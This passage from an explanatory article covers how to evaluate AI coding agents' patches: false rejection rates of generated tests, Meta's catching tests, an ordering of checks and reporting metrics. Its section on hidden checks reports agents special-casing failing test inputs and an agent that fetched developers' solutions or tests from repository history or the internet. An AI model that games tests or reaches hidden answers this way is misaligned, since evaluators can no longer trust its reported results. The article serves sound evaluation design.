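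mistaken share of rejections = (1 − p)(1 − a) / [(1 − p)(1 − a) + p × r]

The next table applies the same rates to different sets of 100 patches.

| Wrong patches among 100 | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches rejected | Mistaken share of rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 45 | 83% |
| 20 | 18 | 40 | 69% |
| 50 | 44 | 25 | 36% |

The first row is closest to patches that have already passed a benchmark's tests, since about one in ten of those is wrong. The real result might be worse, because one set of tests has already missed those faults, so they are probably harder to catch. With 20 wrong patches in 100, the tests would have to accept 78% of the correct patches for half of their rejections to be right.

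The calculation somewhat overstates the number of false rejections. *SWEPatchTest* records neither an acceptance nor a rejection when a run times out or gives no usable result, so some of the 40 correct patches would have no verdict. The researchers also left out issues that most models could easily reproduce, and chose patches that differed from one another, so ordinary patches may be easier to judge.

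A pass from these tests is still informative. Of the 100 patches in the example, about 40 correct ones and at most 2 wrong ones would pass, so the share of wrong patches would fall from 20% of the full set to about 5% of those that pass. A team could use the tests to decide which patches need a careful reading, but it shouldn't automatically reject patches that fail.

### Training on better verdicts

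The same researchers used these measurements to train a model. They started with one already trained to repair code and added examples of test writing, chosen by how well the resulting tests separated correct patches from wrong ones. With the largest set of examples, the share of tasks with fully valid tests rose from 1.29% to 3.88%. The model's average resolve rate on repair tasks also rose, from 67.5% to 71.8% on SWE-bench Verified, from 55.1% to 63.3% on SWE-bench Multilingual and from 46.6% to 50.7% on SWE-Bench Pro.

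Most of this gain seems to come from practice at writing tests. When the researchers chose examples only by whether the tests recognised the reference patch, repair improved by 1.9 to 7.0 points. Choosing the same amount of data by the tests' verdicts on many patches added less than another point on each benchmark.

Fairer tests also helped in reinforcement learning. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model on either 512 original tasks or 512 audited tasks of similar difficulty. Over three runs each, training on the audited tasks gave average resolve rates 2.4 points higher on SWE-bench Verified and 2.7 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved gave no such gain.

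Studies agree less on whether tests that catch more wrong patches also help. Zhang and colleagues added such tests and found no detectable difference, though the new tests caught only a quarter of the wrong patches that had been passing. Liu and colleagues strengthened the tests on 4,889 tasks and found a clear improvement. After 200 training steps, their model resolved 59.1% of held-out tasks, more than the model trained with the original tests did at any checkpoint up to step 350. They changed far more tasks than Zhang and colleagues did, but most of their comparisons rest on one run per condition.

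### Meta's tests for a single change

Meta has tried to make false alarms easy to dismiss. Its hardening tests have to pass on the current code, but a catching test should pass on the code before a faulty change and fail once the change is made. Catching tests have to be ready before a person reviews the change, and Harman and colleagues say this typically leaves about eight hours. Developers can't add a catching test to the test suite while it fails, so they either fix the change or throw the test away. Meta (2026) presents this as an advantage now that agents produce code so quickly, because nobody has to maintain the tests.

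In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a test a weak catch if it passes on the old code and fails on the new code, and a strong catch if the failure also reveals a real bug. Many weak catches only detect changes the developer intended.

Meta generates catching tests in two ways. The simpler one treats the proposed change as a mutant and asks a language model for a test that distinguishes it from the old code. In the other, the model infers the purpose of the change and lists mistakes someone might make in implementing it. For each possible mistake, it writes a mutant of the old code and a test that would detect the mutant. The system then runs these tests on the real change. The first method produced a weak catch for 4.0% of the changes it tested and the second for 7.9%, compared with 1.6% for tests from Meta's mutation-based hardening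 system.

Becker and colleagues analysed 22,126 tests, including those from the methods they used for comparison, and found 231 weak catches. They then used two kinds of filter to identify false alarms. The first applies fixed rules. Some rules discard tests that failed for a poor reason, such as a broken test environment or a requirement that the code call a function a certain number of times. Others flag suspicious failures, such as any change in behaviour when the developer meant only to reorganise the code. The second kind uses several language models to judge whether the developer would find the new behaviour surprising.

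People examined about 600 weak catches, along with the model-based scores, to develop the filters. Discarding the lowest-scoring catches cut human review by about 70%. Becker and colleagues believe this lost no real bugs, but they didn't measure how many bugs the whole system missed.

Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, they contacted engineers about 41 of the remaining failures. Eight were real bugs, and four of those would have caused serious failures in use. So about four in five of these alarms were false even after filtering and human review.

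The engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, because they were first shown a description of the change in behaviour and asked whether they expected it. If an agent replaced Version C of the shop's function with Version A, a developer might be told that [7, 9, 7] used to return [7, 9] and now returns [7, 9, 7], and could answer without reading a test. A change in the order of items in a large data structure would take much longer to check, so Meta's rules favour alarms that engineers can assess quickly.

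The system also runs only on changes that a separate model classifies as risky, using computers that would otherwise be idle overnight. Finding four serious bugs from 41 messages seems worth the engineers' time, though the rate would probably be lower if Meta tested every change.

### An order for the checks

A team can combine several methods by running the less demanding checks on every patch and saving the more demanding ones for patches whose failure would do real harm. The following order is a proposal, based on how much computing and people's time each check takes.

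| Check | What a failure suggests | Who decides whether it was fair | What to hide from the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun all earlier tests | The patch changed behaviour that someone wanted to keep | The maintainer of that behaviour | Nothing |
| Mutate the changed lines | The tests would miss a mistake there | A reviewer who knows the requirements | The inputs of any new tests |
| Apply metamorphic relations | The patch gives inconsistent results, or the relation is false | Whoever maintains the function's documentation | The generated inputs |
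| Double the inputs | The cost grows too fast for the expected use | Whoever is responsible for the service | The generated data |
| Run a follow-on task | The patch makes planned work harder | The maintainers | The task |

The first check should cover the whole project, including any other patches about to be merged. A test failure is strong evidence of a problem, because a developer once specified the expected result. But the new request may be meant to change that result, so the maintainer should decide whether it still applies before the agent edits or deletes the test.

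A surviving mutant reveals a weakness in the tests, so it is not a reason to reject the patch. The reviewer decides whether the mutant violates the program's requirements. If the shop's documentation requires sorted lists, a mutant that fails only on unsorted ones doesn't matter. If the mutant does violate a requirement, someone writes a test that kills it, taking the expected result from the issue or the documentation. If the patch fails this test, it has a fault.

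When a metamorphic relation fails, the tester can run the same inputs on the code from before the patch. If the relation held on the old code, the patch probably changed the code's behavior. If it failed on the old code too, the relation may be false or the fault may be older than the patch. For example, Version A's failure on a list joined to itself is a fault only if the function is supposed to accept unsorted lists.

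Version B is fast enough for the shop's annual report if sales stay modest, so a growth exponent of 2 isn't a failure in itself. Whoever is responsible for the report should set the expected number of orders and the time limit before anyone measures the patch.

The follow-on task costs the most to run because an agent has to attempt it several times. It also needs a comparison, such as the same task starting from another patch for the original issue, because otherwise a failure may only mean the task is hard. Maintainers should choose the task from work they already plan to do, since an invented one could penalise a patch for leaving out something nobody will need.

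Before a team lets a new check block patches, it should try the check on several patches that are known to be correct and solve the problem in different ways. Trying it on the reference patch alone isn't enough, as the WALinuxAgent test shows.

### Keeping some checks hidden

Wu and colleagues separate the checks an agent can use while it works from those kept for the final assessment. An agent that sees a failing test can keep editing until the test passes, perhaps by adding a special case for the input [7, 9, 7]. If it sees the follow-on task in advance, it may build that feature early and leave maintainers with code they didn't ask for.

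The requirements should stay visible, because hiding them would recreate the unfair tests that OpenAI found. The shop could tell the agent that orders may arrive in any sequence and that the report must handle 1.2 million of them in ten minutes, but keep the test lists hidden. After showing an agent a failing input, the team needs a new one for the next assessment. Preferably, a person or a different model should write the hidden tests, since the model that wrote the patch may misread the issue the same way again.

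An agent can still find tests that are kept out of its prompt. Liu and colleagues examined 60 attempts at SWE-bench Pro tasks by an agent with ordinary access to the repository's history and the internet. In 19 attempts, the agent used the history or the internet to get the developers' solution or tests. It resolved 39 tasks with this access and 30 when the researchers removed the later history and blocked the network.

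### Reporting the results separately

An evaluation of coding agents should report at least three results:

- Present success is the share of tasks on which the agent's patch passes the tests for the requested change and all earlier tests.
- Survival is how well the successful patches hold up under the chosen perturbations. The weighted survival score can summarise this, alongside the result for each perturbation.
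- The false rejection rate is the share of known correct patches that the checks fail.

The survival figure is hard to interpret without the false rejection rate. Suppose 90 of 100 patches would survive, and the checks wrongly reject a fifth of those and correctly reject nine of the other ten. The checks would then pass 72 good patches and 1 bad one, so the measured survival rate would be 73% instead of 90%.

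The ranking of agents can depend on how their results are combined into a single score, which reinforcement learning usually needs as a reward. In *SWEPatchTest*, Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 75.1 to 64.1 on a score that balances rejecting wrong patches against accepting correct ones. GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 9.2% to 7.1% on the share of tasks with fully valid tests, although that difference could be chance.

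The right balance also varies between projects. A bank may accept many false alarms to avoid one wrong payment, while a researcher writing a single-use script may care only about whether it works now. Both can calculate a total from the separate results using their own weights, which they couldn't do if they had only someone else's total.

Wu and colleagues also recommend reporting the undecided cases and the cost of the checks. Undecided cases can change the conclusion, as the wide range of estimates from the PatchDiff study showed.
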